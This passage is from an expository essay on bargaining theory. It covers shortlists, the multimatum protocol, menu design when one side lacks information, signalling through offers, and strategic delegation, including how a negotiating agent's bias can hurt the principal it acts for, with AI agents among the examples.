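The shortlist did better in every row, though the difference in the third was not statistically significant. Between 26% and 50% of subjects played veto-rank truthfully, depending on the rankings. Experience didn't make up for veto-rank's weaknesses. With the mixed rankings, 19% of veto-rank outcomes left someone below their middle choice in groups that played these rankings early in the session, compared with 24% in groups that played them late. With shortlists, the share fell from 16% to 6%. Confusion or unusual generosity may explain some of the remaining failures. When groups played the opposed rankings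 last, four subjects accounted for 20 of the 24 shortlist outcomes other than *c*.

The third row needs a different explanation. There the rankings were *a, b, c, d, e* and *c, b, a, d, e*, so *b* was an obvious compromise. A selfish proposer with the first ranking should leave *b* out and list *a, d, e*, expecting the chooser to settle for *a*. Some choosers picked *d* or *e* instead, which cost both sides money. Such retaliation was rare when the rankings were opposed only on the top two options and the proposer had no compromise to leave out. De Clippel and colleagues conclude that people punish a greedy list when the proposer could have made a fairer one. Proposers seem to have anticipated this, since 42% of them included *b*. The theory failed here because it had the choosers' preferences wrong, assuming that they cared only about their own money.

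### The multimatum

The shortlist's length is set outside the negotiation. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) instead lets the first side choose how many outcomes to propose. The second side either picks one of them, which ends the negotiation, or rejects the whole set and proposes another that is at least as large. The first side must then pick from this second set.

Suppose two firms have agreed to build a shared depot on the road between their plants. The road runs from 0 to 1, the first firm's plant is at 0 and the second's is at 1, and each wants the depot as close as possible. The size of an offer is the length of road that it covers. We can solve the game backwards:

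- At the last step, the first firm picks the point nearest to 0 in whatever set it faces.
- If the first firm's offer had length *m*, the second firm's best reply is the stretch from 1 − *m* to 1. The first firm then picks 1 − *m*.
- The second firm accepts the original offer if it contains a point at least as close to 1 as 1 − *m*.
- The first firm therefore does best to offer the half of the road from 0 to 1/2, and the depot goes at 1/2.

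Other offers are worse for the first firm. If it offers only 0 to 0.2, the second firm refuses and offers 0.8 to 1, so the depot goes at 0.8. If it offers 0 to 0.7, the second firm accepts and picks 0.7. If it offers half the road, the second firm gains nothing by refusing, because the first firm would pick 1/2 from the counter-offer.

For less symmetrical cases, Echenique and Núñez need a way to weigh one side's gain against the other's loss without using money. They score an outcome by the share of all possible outcomes that a party likes no better. Let *L*ᵢ(*x*) be the set of outcomes that party *i* likes no better than *x*, and let ν measure the size of a set, with everything together having size 1. A compromise solution makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible:

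$$\max_{x \in X} \; \min\{\nu(L_1(x)),\ \nu(L_2(x))\}$$

On the depot road, the first firm's score is 1 − *x* and the second's is *x*, so the compromise is 1/2. If the second firm's ideal were 1/2 instead of 1, the compromise would be 1/3, even though the midpoint of the two ideals is 1/4. The second firm would then have alternatives on both sides of its ideal, so each step away from the ideal would leave twice as many alternatives that it prefers to the outcome. At 1/3, each firm would like the outcome at least as well as two thirds of the points on the road.

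Their main theorem is that, in what they call regular problems, the subgame-perfect equilibrium outcomes of the multimatum are exactly the compromise solutions. In such an equilibrium, each side's plan is the best available at every stage, including stages that play never reaches. The argument relies on both sides having the same score at a compromise *x*\* in a regular problem. The first side can offer everything that the second likes no better than *x*\*. The second can then pick *x*\* or refuse, but if it refuses, it must offer a set at least as large, from which the first side would get something it likes at least as well as *x*\*. Since *x*\* is efficient, the second side can't gain by refusing. If the first side tries to get more by offering a smaller set, the second can reply with a set in which *x*\* is the first side's best option.

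A problem is regular if, at every compromise solution, each side has an outcome it likes better arbitrarily close by. On the depot road, this rules out a compromise that is one firm's ideal. The theorem also assumes that the range of outcomes is continuous, that preferences have no jumps, and that neither party is indifferent across a sizeable block of outcomes. The measure ν must give some size to every region but none to any single point.

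Under these conditions the outcome is efficient, and the order of moves gives neither side an advantage, because each side likes all compromise solutions equally. The designer doesn't need to know anyone's preferences, though the two sides need to know each other's. The designer also doesn't need the parties to play a particular equilibrium, since every equilibrium leads to a compromise.

The multimatum has some significant gaps. It works only for two parties, and the first side can't walk away from the counter-offer. Most commercial negotiations would need a version in which either side can fall back on a status quo, which Echenique and Núñez leave for later work. They also haven't tested the protocol on people, and suggest that the second side's feelings about fairness may affect how it answers the first offer. That seems a reasonable worry, given the retaliation in de Clippel and colleagues'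 experiment.

### Who decides what counts as large?

The compromise depends on how the parties measure size. If the two firms measure an offer by the number of building plots it contains, and half of all plots lie in the first fifth of the road, the depot goes at 0.2. More generally, Echenique and Núñez prove that any efficient outcome that isn't either side's ideal is a compromise solution under some measure of size. The parties can therefore dispute the measure as much as the outcome itself, and Echenique and Núñez say that they need one they accept as natural.

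The same problem arises with shortlists, where size is the number of candidates. In the opposed example, the shortlist of three out of five led to *c*. If the proposer could first add two near-copies of *a* to the pool, there would be seven candidates and a shortlist of four. The proposer could then list *b* and the three versions of *a*, and the chooser would pick *b*. An agency draws up the pool for arbitrators, which prevents this. AI agents negotiating a contract can very easily invent variants of a clause, so under a rule that counts options, someone else must decide which ones are really different.

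A minimum menu size weakens the proposer most when the two sides' interests are completely opposed. With the five opposed candidates, each extra name on the shortlist moves the outcome one place down the proposer's ranking. A list of one gives the proposer *a*, a list of two gives it *b*, and a list of all five gives the chooser *e*. On the depot road, a firm that must offer at least a length *m* and faces no counter-offer gets the depot at *m*.

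The effect is weaker when the proposer can pad the menu with options the chooser doesn't want. In the earlier example, the manufacturer would like to commit 30% of its orders but accepts a single offer of 60%. If a new rule makes the supplier offer one or more ranges covering at least 40 percentage points in total, the supplier can offer everything from 60% to 100%, and the manufacturer still picks 60%. A 50-point minimum lowers the outcome only to 55%, because the supplier can offer 55% to 100% and add 0% to 5%, none of which the manufacturer prefers to 55%. The minimum would have to be 80 points to bring the share down to 40%. If neither side could walk away, the multimatum would do slightly better for the manufacturer than the 50-point rule, with a compromise at about 53%.

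## What should the proposer offer when it does not know what the other side will accept?

A supplier that knows the manufacturer's ideal share of orders can ask for twice that share, up to 100%, and the manufacturer will accept. Without that knowledge, any single request risks being so high that some manufacturers reject it, or so low that the supplier gives up orders others would have committed. A menu reduces this risk because different manufacturers can pick different shares, but every low share on it also tempts manufacturers that would otherwise have accepted a higher one. Kartik and colleagues worked out which menu handles this trade-off best.

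### How much compromise to put on the menu

The status quo is again 0 and the proposer's ideal is 1, but the chooser's ideal *v* is now private. The proposer knows only its probability distribution. *F*(*v*) is the probability that the ideal is at most *v*, and the density *f*(*v*) measures how likely ideals near *v* are. The chooser picks whichever is closest to its ideal from the proposer's offers and the status quo.

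The proposer loses nothing by listing its own ideal, since anyone who picks it would otherwise have picked something the proposer likes less. It gains nothing by listing shares below 0 or above 1. The open question is how many compromises to add, and the best menu usually takes one of three forms:

- every share from 0 to 1, which Kartik and colleagues call full delegation;
- the proposer's ideal alone, or no compromise;
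- every share from some minimum *c* up to 1, or interval delegation.

The first two are the extreme cases of the third. Faced with the menu [*c*, 1], a chooser with an ideal below *c*/2 refuses, one with an ideal between *c*/2 and *c* takes *c*, and one with a higher ideal gets exactly what it wants. If all ideals lie between 0 and 1 and the proposer cares only about the average share, the menu is worth

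$$W(c) = c\,[F(c) - F(c/2)] + \int_c^1 v f(v)\,dv$$

When ideals are spread evenly, the first term is *c*²/2 and the second is (1 − *c*²)/2, so every menu of this form yields 1/2. If the supplier sets a higher minimum, its gain from the manufacturers that stay equals its loss from those that leave. Under other distributions, some menus yield more than others. The table gives the average share of orders that the supplier gets.

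| How the ideals are spread | Full menu | 100% alone | Best menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, *f*(*v*) = 1 | 50% | 50% | Any minimum |
| Mostly low, *f*(*v*) = 2(1 − *v*) | 33% | 25% | Full menu |
| Mostly high, *f*(*v*) = 2*v* | 67% | 75% | 100% alone |
| Peaked at 25% | 42% | 33% | 44% to 100%, which yields 43% |

In the last row, the density rises in a straight line from 0% to its peak at 25%, then falls in a straight line to 100%.

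To see why the slope matters, suppose the supplier removes every option between 40% and 60% from the menu. Manufacturers with ideals between 40% and 50% then choose 40%, and those with ideals between 50% and 60% choose 60%. The supplier gains only if more manufacturers are in the upper half of the gap than in the lower half. That is never true when the density is falling, so the supplier should keep every option. If the density is rising, it is always true, and the supplier should remove everything between 0% and 100%.

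For a proposer that cares only about the average, the full menu is best exactly when the density never rises between 0 and 1. The ideal alone is best exactly when, for all *s* < 1/2 < *t*,

$$\frac{F(t)-F(1/2)}{t-1/2} \;\ge\; \frac{F(1/2)-F(s)}{1/2-s}$$

The average density of ideals over any stretch starting at 1/2 must be at least as high as over any stretch ending there. A minimum *c* between 0 and 1 is best when two conditions hold. First, the density never rises over the range above *c*. Second, the average density between *c*/2 and *c* is no higher than between *c*/2 and any point between *c*/2 and *c*, and no lower than over any stretch ending at *c*/2. A single-peaked density always leads to one of these three menus, and when the conditions hold, adding lotteries can't improve on them.

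For some distributions, the best menu is different. If there are two groups of manufacturers, one wanting little and one wanting a lot, the best menu for this proposer can be a range of low shares plus 100%, with nothing in between. If the supplier is sure that every manufacturer wants at least 20%, it should never start the menu below 40%, since even the least willing manufacturer will accept that.

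A proposer that dislikes risk should compromise more. Let *u* be its utility and κ the smallest value of −*u*″ between 0 and 1, which measures how sharply the utility curves. The full menu is then best if

$$\kappa F(v) - u'(v) f(v) \ \text{ never falls between 0 and 1}$$

Suppose the supplier's loss is the square of its distance from 100%. With evenly spread ideals, its average loss is 1/3 if it offers the full menu and 1/2 if it offers only 100%, so the two offers no longer tie as they do in the table. This supplier should never insist on 100% under any of the table's distributions. Asking for 99% instead adds only 0.0001 to its loss when the manufacturer would have accepted 100%. Manufacturers with ideals between 49.5% and 50% would refuse 100% but accept 99%, and each refusal avoided reduces the supplier's loss by almost 1.

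When the supplier offers the full menu, every manufacturer gets its ideal share, so the supplier loses the advantage it had when it knew that ideal. The outcome is still efficient, which is unusual when one side has private information, because a proposer with this much power usually causes some waste by holding out for more.

### Menus compared with single offers and talk

The peaked case shows how much a range is worth. If the supplier could make only one offer, it would do best to ask for 67% of orders. About 41% of manufacturers would refuse, so the supplier would average just under 40%.

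Steven Matthews's *Veto Threats* (1989) lets the chooser first send a non-binding message that has no direct effect on either side's payoff. In our example, manufacturers with ideals above about 82% say they will go along, and the supplier asks them for 100%. The rest threaten to refuse, and the supplier asks them for 63%. This raises the supplier's average to 41%, but 38% of manufacturers still refuse. With the menu from 44% to 100%, only 19% refuse and the supplier averages 43%. No manufacturer is worse off with the menu than with the single offer or the exchange of messages, and many are better off.

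Kartik and colleagues proved that this ordering holds under fairly general conditions. When the supplier lowers a single offer, it gets less from every manufacturer that would have accepted the old one. When it lowers the bottom of a range, manufacturers with ideals above the old minimum still choose their ideals, so the supplier loses less and makes a larger concession.

The comparison assumes that the chooser learns nothing from the menu and that a refusal is final. The later cases show that both assumptions matter a great deal.

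### Closer alignment means a shorter menu

A manufacturer agrees with the supplier about any two shares whose midpoint is below the manufacturer's ideal, so a higher ideal means they agree on more pairs. If the peak in the example moves from 25% to 50%, the best minimum rises from 44% to 77%, so the chooser gets fewer options when it is more likely to agree with the proposer.

Kartik and colleagues proved this for menus of the form [*c*, 1]. They count the chooser as more aligned if, for any two ideals between 0 and 1, the higher one has become more likely relative to the lower one. Some other upward shifts in the distribution lead to longer menus, so a looser definition isn't enough.

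In Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), closer alignment instead gives the agent more freedom. Suppose a manufacturer lets its buying agent decide how much to order. The right quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows it. The agent always wants to order *b* more than the right quantity, and the manufacturer's loss is the square of the error. If *b* is below 1/2, the manufacturer should let the agent order anything up to 1 − *b*. This cap limits the agent's order when the right quantity is between 1 − 2*b* and 1, and 1 − *b* is the average right quantity in that range. An agent with a bias of 0.1 may order up to 0.9, and one with a bias of 0.3 only up to 0.7.

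The two models differ in why one side gives the other a choice. Holmström's manufacturer has a preferred order that depends on demand, so it needs the agent's information. It limits the choice because the agent's aims differ slightly from its own, and it should loosen the limit as that difference shrinks. The supplier in veto bargaining wants 100% whatever the manufacturer's ideal is. It offers alternatives only because the manufacturer can refuse, and a more agreeable manufacturer is less likely to refuse.

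Kartik and colleagues illustrate the second motive with the funding of the Iraq war. In 2007 Congress passed a bill with an April 2008 deadline for withdrawing troops, and President Bush vetoed it. Congress lacked the votes to override him, so it replaced the deadline with vague metrics that left him more discretion. He got this discretion because he disagreed with Congress and could veto its bills. Real delegation often mixes both motives, though, which makes the two theories hard to test against each other. A firm that leaves options open to another firm may do so partly because the other firm knows more.

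A chooser has some reason to hide how readily it will accept offers. Kartik and colleagues apply their model to a salesperson who earns a higher commission on better products. If wealthier customers tend to care more about quality, the salesperson should show them fewer products, leaving out the cheaper ones. Even if customers could prove how much they value quality, no type of customer would be better off if everyone disclosed this than if no one did, because a salesperson who knows a customer's type offers only the most profitable product that the customer will buy.

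### Two types of manufacturer

With only two types, it's easier to see how one menu item limits what the proposer can get from another. Ali and colleagues study this case as a step towards bargaining over several rounds. Suppose a low type's ideal is 35% of orders and a high type's is 65%. Each side's loss now rises in proportion to the distance from its ideal.

If the supplier knew which type it faced, it would ask the low type for 70% and the high type for 100%. It can't put both on a menu, because the high type would take 70%, which is only 5 points from its ideal. The supplier has two sensible alternatives:

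- It can offer 70% alone, which both types accept.
- It can offer 30% and 100%. The low type takes 30%. The high type is 35 points from its ideal either way and, with ties going to the supplier, takes 100%.

If μ is the probability of the high type, the second menu is better when

$$0.3(1-\mu) + \mu > 0.7, \quad \text{that is, when } \mu > \tfrac{4}{7}$$

If the two types are equally likely, the menu of 30% and 100% yields 65% on average, so the supplier should ask for 70% instead. If 80% of manufacturers are the high type, the menu yields 86% on average.

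The low type does best when it is rare. A supplier that expects mostly low types offers 70%, which is no better for them than refusing. If it expects mostly high types, it offers 30%, which is 5 points short of the low type's ideal. Contrary to the earlier prediction, the menu also gets longer as alignment improves. That prediction compares only unbroken ranges that end at 100%, and a supplier limited to those would still switch from a minimum of 70% to offering only 100% once the high type's probability passed 70%.

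A lottery can do slightly better than any list of fixed shares. The supplier could offer a choice between 100% and a lottery with equal chances of 70% and no deal. A low type is willing to take the lottery because it is indifferent between 70% and no deal. A high type gains 60 points from a 70% share, so it gains 30 points on average from the lottery, the same as from 100%. The supplier now averages 35% from low types instead of 30%.

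### When the supplier can make another offer

Delay can replace that lottery. The supplier could keep asking for 100% and drop to 70% only after a wait long enough to halve the high type's gain. But it would have to stick to this plan, which is difficult. Once a high type has had its chance to accept, a refusal suggests a low type, and the supplier would rather ask for 70% at once than keep waiting.

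Suppose each round of delay reduces both sides' gains by 5%. A high type that accepts 100% gains 30 points. If it expects the supplier to ask for 70% next time, it can wait and gain 57 points, so it refuses too. In ordinary haggling over a price, a seller that can't commit to its price ends up charging roughly what the least eager buyer would pay. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase. Our supplier would similarly end up with about 70% from everyone.

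Ali and colleagues found a way around this, which they call leapfrogging. The supplier first asks for very little, 28.5% in our example. The low type accepts because it expects only demands for 100% afterwards. The high type would gain 28.5 points by accepting and the same by waiting a round for 100%, so it can refuse. After a refusal, the supplier concludes that it faces a high type and has no reason to ask for less than 100%. If 80% of manufacturers are the high type, the supplier averages about 82% after allowing for the delay, compared with 86% from the fixed menu. As the loss from delay shrinks, the difference disappears.

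Leapfrogging works here because a high type can find a small share unattractive. It wouldn't work in a negotiation over price alone. Every buyer prefers a lower price, so a low opening price would attract the eager buyers as well.

The full theorem covers a whole range of types. Suppose the proposer's best menu would be a range [*c*, 1] and both sides are patient. If the game has an equilibrium, it has one in which the proposer does nearly as well without commitment as with it. With ideals spread roughly as in our peaked example, the supplier could open by proposing 0%, in effect suggesting that they drop the talks. Manufacturers with ideals below about 22% would accept, since they would like all the later offers even less. The supplier would then ask for 100% and come down in small steps to 44%, where it could credibly stop because the manufacturers that wanted much less would already have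 accepted 0%.

But the same bargaining game can have another equilibrium, in which the supplier starts high and quickly comes down through the whole range. The supplier then does almost as well as with the full menu, getting about 42% instead of 43% in our example. The difference can be larger for other distributions, and the supplier may even do worse than if it could make only one offer. According to Ali and colleagues, norms determine which equilibrium is played. Knowing everyone's possible preferences is not enough for an agent to work out whether the other side expects the supplier to hold firm or keep conceding.

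The risk that the chooser will wait for a better offer is smallest when the full menu is already the proposer's best option. Kartik and colleagues suggest that the proposer should then offer it in the first round. This leaves the proposer with nothing more to concede, so the chooser has no reason to wait.

### When the menu is a signal

So far the proposer has had no private information. Suppose the supplier's costs may be high or low, and only the supplier knows which. If low-cost and high-cost suppliers offered different menus, the manufacturer could infer the supplier's costs from the menu. Roger Myerson's *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (1983) examines this problem, where the proposer is called the "principal".

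Myerson showed that the proposal itself need not reveal which kind of supplier is making it. Both kinds can propose the same arrangement, in which the manufacturer agrees to take part and the supplier then selects one of two menus. The manufacturer therefore learns whatever the choice of menu reveals only after agreeing. However, the manufacturer may still draw conclusions from an unexpected proposal, and fear of those conclusions may stop the supplier from making it.

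The consequences depend on whether the chooser cares about what the proposer knows. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole analyzed the case where it does not (private values) in 1990 and the case where it does (common values) in 1992. The supplier's costs involve private values, since a given delivery date and price are worth the same to the manufacturer whatever the supplier spends. If the supplier knows how often its parts fail, the values are common, and a surprisingly generous offer may indicate that the parts fail often.

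*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows how badly common values can disrupt an agreement that both sides want. In terms of our example, the supplier knows of several possible redesigns of a part and proposes one. Compared with no redesign, each is worth some amount *x* to the supplier and 2 − *x* to the manufacturer. The values of *x* come independently from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so a random redesign would be worth 1 to each side on average, and 86% of redesigns would benefit both.

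If the manufacturer can't evaluate a redesign at all, the supplier always proposes its own favourite. With *K* redesigns available, the favourite is worth on average

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1K$$

to the supplier. For three redesigns this is 1.83, which leaves the manufacturer with 0.17. For four it is 2.08, so the manufacturer expects a loss and rejects everything. One more possibility for the supplier has ended all trade.

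Now suppose there are eight redesigns and a 25% chance that the manufacturer can evaluate the proposal, but the supplier doesn't know whether it can. In the only equilibrium, the supplier proposes a redesign that benefits both sides about 84% of the time. A manufacturer that can't evaluate the proposal accepts only 17% of the time. If it accepted more often, the supplier would propose harmful redesigns more often. Overall, the two sides agree in 34% of cases, and the expected payoffs are 0.58 for the supplier and 0.10 for the manufacturer. If a lottery chose the redesign instead, the expected payoffs would be 0.90 and 1.03, so the supplier would gain by giving up its right to choose.

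A longer menu can help here even when the chooser has no private knowledge. If the supplier must offer two redesigns and the manufacturer can never tell them apart, the manufacturer will pick at random. The supplier offers its two favourites, but the second is less one-sided than the first, so the manufacturer now accepts whenever there are at most six possible redesigns. The less informed side makes the choice, the reverse of Holmström's model.

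A menu that is too short can make agreement less likely, though. When the manufacturer has a 25% chance of being able to evaluate the options and there are eight or more redesigns, requiring the supplier to offer two lowers the rate of agreement from about a third to about a quarter. With one proposal, the supplier has to choose between satisfying an informed manufacturer and exploiting an uninformed one. With two, it can include a good redesign for the first and a bad one for the second, so an uninformed manufacturer, unable to tell them apart, refuses both. In this example, when the number of redesigns is large, the menu must contain at least about 37% of them to win an uninformed manufacturer's trust. A menu of three may therefore reassure a chooser when there are five possible options but could put it off when there are a hundred.

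### When an offer can be any mechanism

Private values are easier to handle. According to *Bargaining with Mechanisms and Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Pęski, 2024), the proposer's private information does not affect what it can earn in a one-off sale for money. But if bargaining continues after a refusal, the chooser's expected payoff from refusing depends on what it believes about the proposer after seeing the offer, so the offer matters as a signal again.

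In *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (Pęski, 2022), each side can propose any procedure for settling the matter, such as a price, a menu or a further round of bargaining under different rules. Suppose Firm A and Firm B have one patent left to divide when they close their joint venture. Everyone knows it is worth *v* to Firm B, but only Firm A knows its value *u* to Firm A. In each round, Firm A makes the proposal with probability β and Firm B with probability 1 − β. If the other side accepts, the procedure binds both. Otherwise they try again after a delay that makes a deal worth less.

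If both values were known, Firm A would expect a fraction β of the larger one. With *u* private, Pęski proved that Firm B's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. It is the most that Firm B could get from any menu that leaves every type of Firm A at least as well off as if its value were known. Three items are enough:

$$\{(0,\,-\alpha v),\ (\alpha,\,0),\ (1,\,(1-\alpha)p)\}$$

The first number in each pair is the probability that Firm A gets the patent, and the second is what it pays Firm B. In effect, Firm A starts with a share α of the patent. It can sell this share to Firm B, let a lottery decide who gets the patent, or buy the rest. When the firms lose little from delay, α is close to β. The price *p* maximises (*p* − *v*) times the probability that *u* is at least *p*.

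Suppose the patent is worth $400,000 to Firm B, its value to Firm A is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $1 million, and each firm is equally likely to propose. The price *p* is then $700,000, and Firm A has these choices:

| Firm A's choice | Who picks it | Firm B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sell its half for $200,000 | Value below $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Toss a coin for the patent | Value between $400,000 and $700,000 | $200,000 on average |
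| Buy the other half for $350,000 | Value above $700,000 | $350,000 |

Firm B expects $245,000, compared with $290,000 if it always knew Firm A's value. Half of the $45,000 difference goes to Firm A when its value is high. The other half is wasted, because a coin toss sometimes gives the patent to Firm B when it is worth more to Firm A.

This prediction is much more specific than usual, because bargaining of this kind typically has many equilibria when the two sides can propose only simple deals. One cause is that a proposal can change the other side's beliefs in a way that hurts the proposer. If Firm A proposed the menu above, Firm B might conclude that only a firm with a very high value would do so, and refuse in the hope of a higher price. Firm A can protect itself by proposing a menu of menus, in which Firm B names the price *p* and Firm A then chooses whether to sell, toss the coin or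 buy. Firm B can then name the price that suits whatever it believes, so it has no reason to refuse.

With menus, the Coase conjecture also fails here. If Firm B makes all the proposals, it offers the patent for $700,000 and never has to lower the price. Refusing a simple price suggests that Firm A's value is low, so Firm B would then want to charge less. But every type of Firm A can accept a menu that includes the option not to buy, so refusing the menu doesn't suggest a low value, and Firm A gains nothing by waiting. The accepted menu must be binding, although Pęski found that letting the firms renegotiate by mutual consent wouldn't reduce Firm B's payoff in his version of the game.

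When both firms' values are private, the prediction is less complete. Pęski covers the case where each firm's value has only two possible levels. Each firm's expected payoff is at least its probability of proposing times the payoff it would expect if it owned the patent and could name one price. Suppose the patent is worth $200,000 to Firm A, and either $400,000 or $1 million to Firm B with equal probability. If Firm A owned the patent, it would ask for $1 million and expect $600,000. With an even chance of proposing, its expected payoff is therefore at least $300,000.

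These guarantees can leave part of the surplus unassigned, but never more than 6.25% of the highest possible value. As the loss from delay approaches zero, all of this unassigned part goes to the firm whose lower possible value is smaller. Pęski says the argument is hard to extend beyond two levels.

Contracts with several terms raise a further difficulty. In *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Mechanisms*, Pęski models two sides dividing a pie whose parts they value differently, where only one side's preferences are private. With two parts and frequent offers, bargaining again leads to a single outcome, which is the uninformed side's best menu among those that give every type of the informed side at least what it would get if its preferences were known. With more than two parts, there is an equilibrium in which the informed side gets less than that.

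## What changes when each bargainer acts for someone else?

When an agent bargains for a principal, the agent's preferences decide the outcome, but the principal has to live with it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore judges language models by whether they advance their principals' economic interests, not by whether they bargain like people. One failure it looks for is accepting a deal that is worse for the principal than no deal. Under some protocols, even a tiny bias is enough to cause this.

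### An agent with a bias

In the earlier negotiation over next year's orders, the manufacturer's ideal is still *v*, and its loss is the distance between the outcome and *v*. But its agent may act as if the ideal were *v* + *b*. The bias *b* may come from a careless briefing, the agent's training or deliberate instructions.

If the supplier knows *v* + *b* and makes a single final offer, it now asks for 2(*v* + *b*), as long as this is at most 1. Compared with no deal, the manufacturer then gains

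$$v - |2(v+b) - v| \;=\; v - |v+2b|$$

For any positive *b* this equals −2*b*, so the manufacturer would have been better off with no deal. A faithful agent already accepts terms that gain its principal nothing, so any positive bias causes a loss. But a bias of −*v*/2 gives the manufacturer exactly *v*.

If the supplier offers the full menu, the agent picks *v* + *b*, and the manufacturer ends up a distance |*b*| from its ideal. A positive bias leaves the manufacturer worse off than no deal only when *b* exceeds *v*. A negative bias of that size just makes the agent pick 0%. The table shows the results for a manufacturer whose ideal is 30%, with gains over no deal in percentage points.

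| Agent's bias | Share after a single offer | Manufacturer's gain | Share from the full menu | Manufacturer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 30% | 30 | 15% | 15 |
| −5 | 50% | 10 | 25% | 25 |
| None | 60% | 0 | 30% | 30 |
| +5 | 70% | −10 | 35% | 25 |
| +15 | 90% | −30 | 45% | 15 |
| +35 | 100% | −40 | 65% | −5 |

The best agent to send therefore depends on the protocol. A faithful agent is best against a full menu, while an agent that wants half as much as its principal is best against a single offer. That tough agent would refuse everything on the menu from 44% to 100%, which suited a supplier that didn't know the manufacturer's ideal, whereas a faithful agent would take 44% and gain 16 points. Any agent with a bias between −8 and +14 would also take 44%, so this menu makes moderate biases harmless. But if many manufacturers started sending tough agents, the supplier would face lower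 apparent ideals and redesign its menu accordingly.

The supplier's agent may be biased too. If it earns a fee for every deal it closes, it will want to offer the full menu, which nobody refuses. When most manufacturers have high ideals, the full menu brings the supplier 67% of orders on average instead of 75%. *Delegated Contracting* (2025) models a remedy in which the principal decides which menus its delegate may offer. The delegate picks one of these, and the other side then picks an option or opts out. The supplier could forbid menus that include low shares and still let its agent use what the agent knows about each customer.

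### Misleading one's own agent

A manufacturer that knows its agent's bias can correct for it by misreporting its ideal to the agent. If the agent adds 5 percentage points to whatever ideal it is given, a manufacturer that wants 30% can report 25%, and the agent will choose 30% from the full menu.

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proved a general version of this. The most a principal can gain by misreporting to its own agent is the difference between what the agent achieves after an honest report and the best it would have achieved after any report. Dube calls this difference the agent's within-range regret. An honest report is best exactly when the regret is zero. An agent with zero regret can still perform badly, since an agent that ignores its instructions also has zero regret.

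An obedient agent can have positive regret. Suppose an agent bids whatever value its principal reports, the true value is $900, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $1,000. As with the delivery slot earlier, honesty is best in a second-price auction but earns nothing in a first-price one. In the first-price auction, reporting $450 wins 45% of the time and earns $450 per win, or $202.50 on average.

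Dube takes everyone else's behaviour as given. In the single-offer case, the supplier changes its offer when it faces a different agent, which gives the manufacturer another reason to want an agent whose preferences differ from its own.

### Sending a tougher agent

Economists call this strategic delegation. The idea goes back at least to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), in which a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to persuade the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him. Suppose instead that the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the agent gets the house for $16,000, because it can't pay more.

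Schelling says an agent can help its principal bargain if its instructions are hard to change or if it has incentives of its own. A motorist's threat to sue over a damaged car isn't very convincing, but an insurance company is more likely to follow through because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives salespeople, lawyers and sports agents as other examples of agents whom principals use strategically.

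A commitment works only if the other side can see it and the principal can't undo it. If the buyer has bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller may offer that third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. An AI agent's instructions are usually even easier to undo, because its principal can rewrite them in seconds. A manufacturer that wants to commit itself would have to show the supplier its agent's instructions and show that it can't change them.

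When both sides try this, they may lose the deal. Suppose the manufacturer's agent accepts at most 30% of orders, while the supplier's agent prefers no deal to anything below 50%. The agents won't agree, although both the manufacturer and the supplier would gain from any share between zero and 60%. Schelling describes the same danger for two people who bargain by letter and each sign a final offer before the other's arrives.

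Delegation can also leave everyone worse off without a breakdown. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) notes that firms that set their output at the same time would all earn more if none of them delegated. To illustrate, suppose two identical firms sell in a market where the price starts at $30 above cost and falls by $1 with each extra unit sold. If both owners set output themselves, each earns $100. If only one visibly rewards a manager for sales as well as profit, that manager produces more and the rival cuts back, so the first owner earns $112.50 and the second $56.25. If both owners do this, each earns $72.

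With a wider choice of contracts, delegation can have the opposite effect. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the agents' contracts, any efficient outcome of the original game can become the only equilibrium of the game with agents. So two principals could cooperate through their agents when they couldn't have done so themselves. But because this holds for every efficient outcome, the theorem is little help in predicting which one will occur.

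### When the instructions are secret

Firms rarely show each other their agents' contracts. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that hiring an agent under a secret contract doesn't change the set of equilibrium outcomes, provided that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and everyone knows that some contract solves the usual incentive problems between them. The other side can respond only to the instructions it expects the agent to have, so secretly giving the agent tougher instructions doesn't improve the other side's offer.

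Katz also described an exception. When the conditions fail, as they typically do, a contract written only to motivate the agent or share risk may commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a supplier might reasonably expect an agent that earns a percentage of savings to hold out for a low price, even without seeing the exact terms.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found a second gap in the objection. Suppose a manufacturer with an ideal of 30% bargains for itself and threatens to refuse anything higher. If the supplier believes the threat and offers 30%, neither side can gain by changing only its own plan, so this is an equilibrium in Katz's sense. Reasoning backwards normally rules it out, because the manufacturer would accept 50% if offered it. But an agent instructed to refuse 50% would refuse it. Delegation may therefore make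 an existing equilibrium credible even if it creates no new ones in Katz's sense.

In their example, a proposer can make a low offer, worth $5 to itself and $1 to the responder, or a high offer, worth $1 to itself and $5 to the responder. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. On its own, the responder accepts the low offer. It can instead hire a delegate on one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the delegate only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, and the weak contract pays for accepting either offer.

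The proposer sees whether the responder has hired a delegate, but not which contract the delegate has, so there are two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, hiring is pointless because the proposer would think the delegate's contract at least 20% likely to be weak and would make the low offer anyway. In the second, the responder hires a delegate, the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough, and the proposer makes the high offer.

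Koçkesen and Ok find the first kind implausible. Hiring a delegate costs money, and one on the weak contract would bring in only $1, which the responder could get without hiring anyone. A proposer that meets a delegate should therefore conclude that the delegate's contract is tough. Koçkesen and Ok extend this argument to a large class of games in which one side can delegate, hiring is fairly cheap and nobody can renegotiate the contract.

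The argument is weaker for AI agents. A firm may use one to save staff time and give it ordinary instructions, so a supplier learns little from meeting one. The experiments discussed later address whether a prompt can reliably make a language model more patient.

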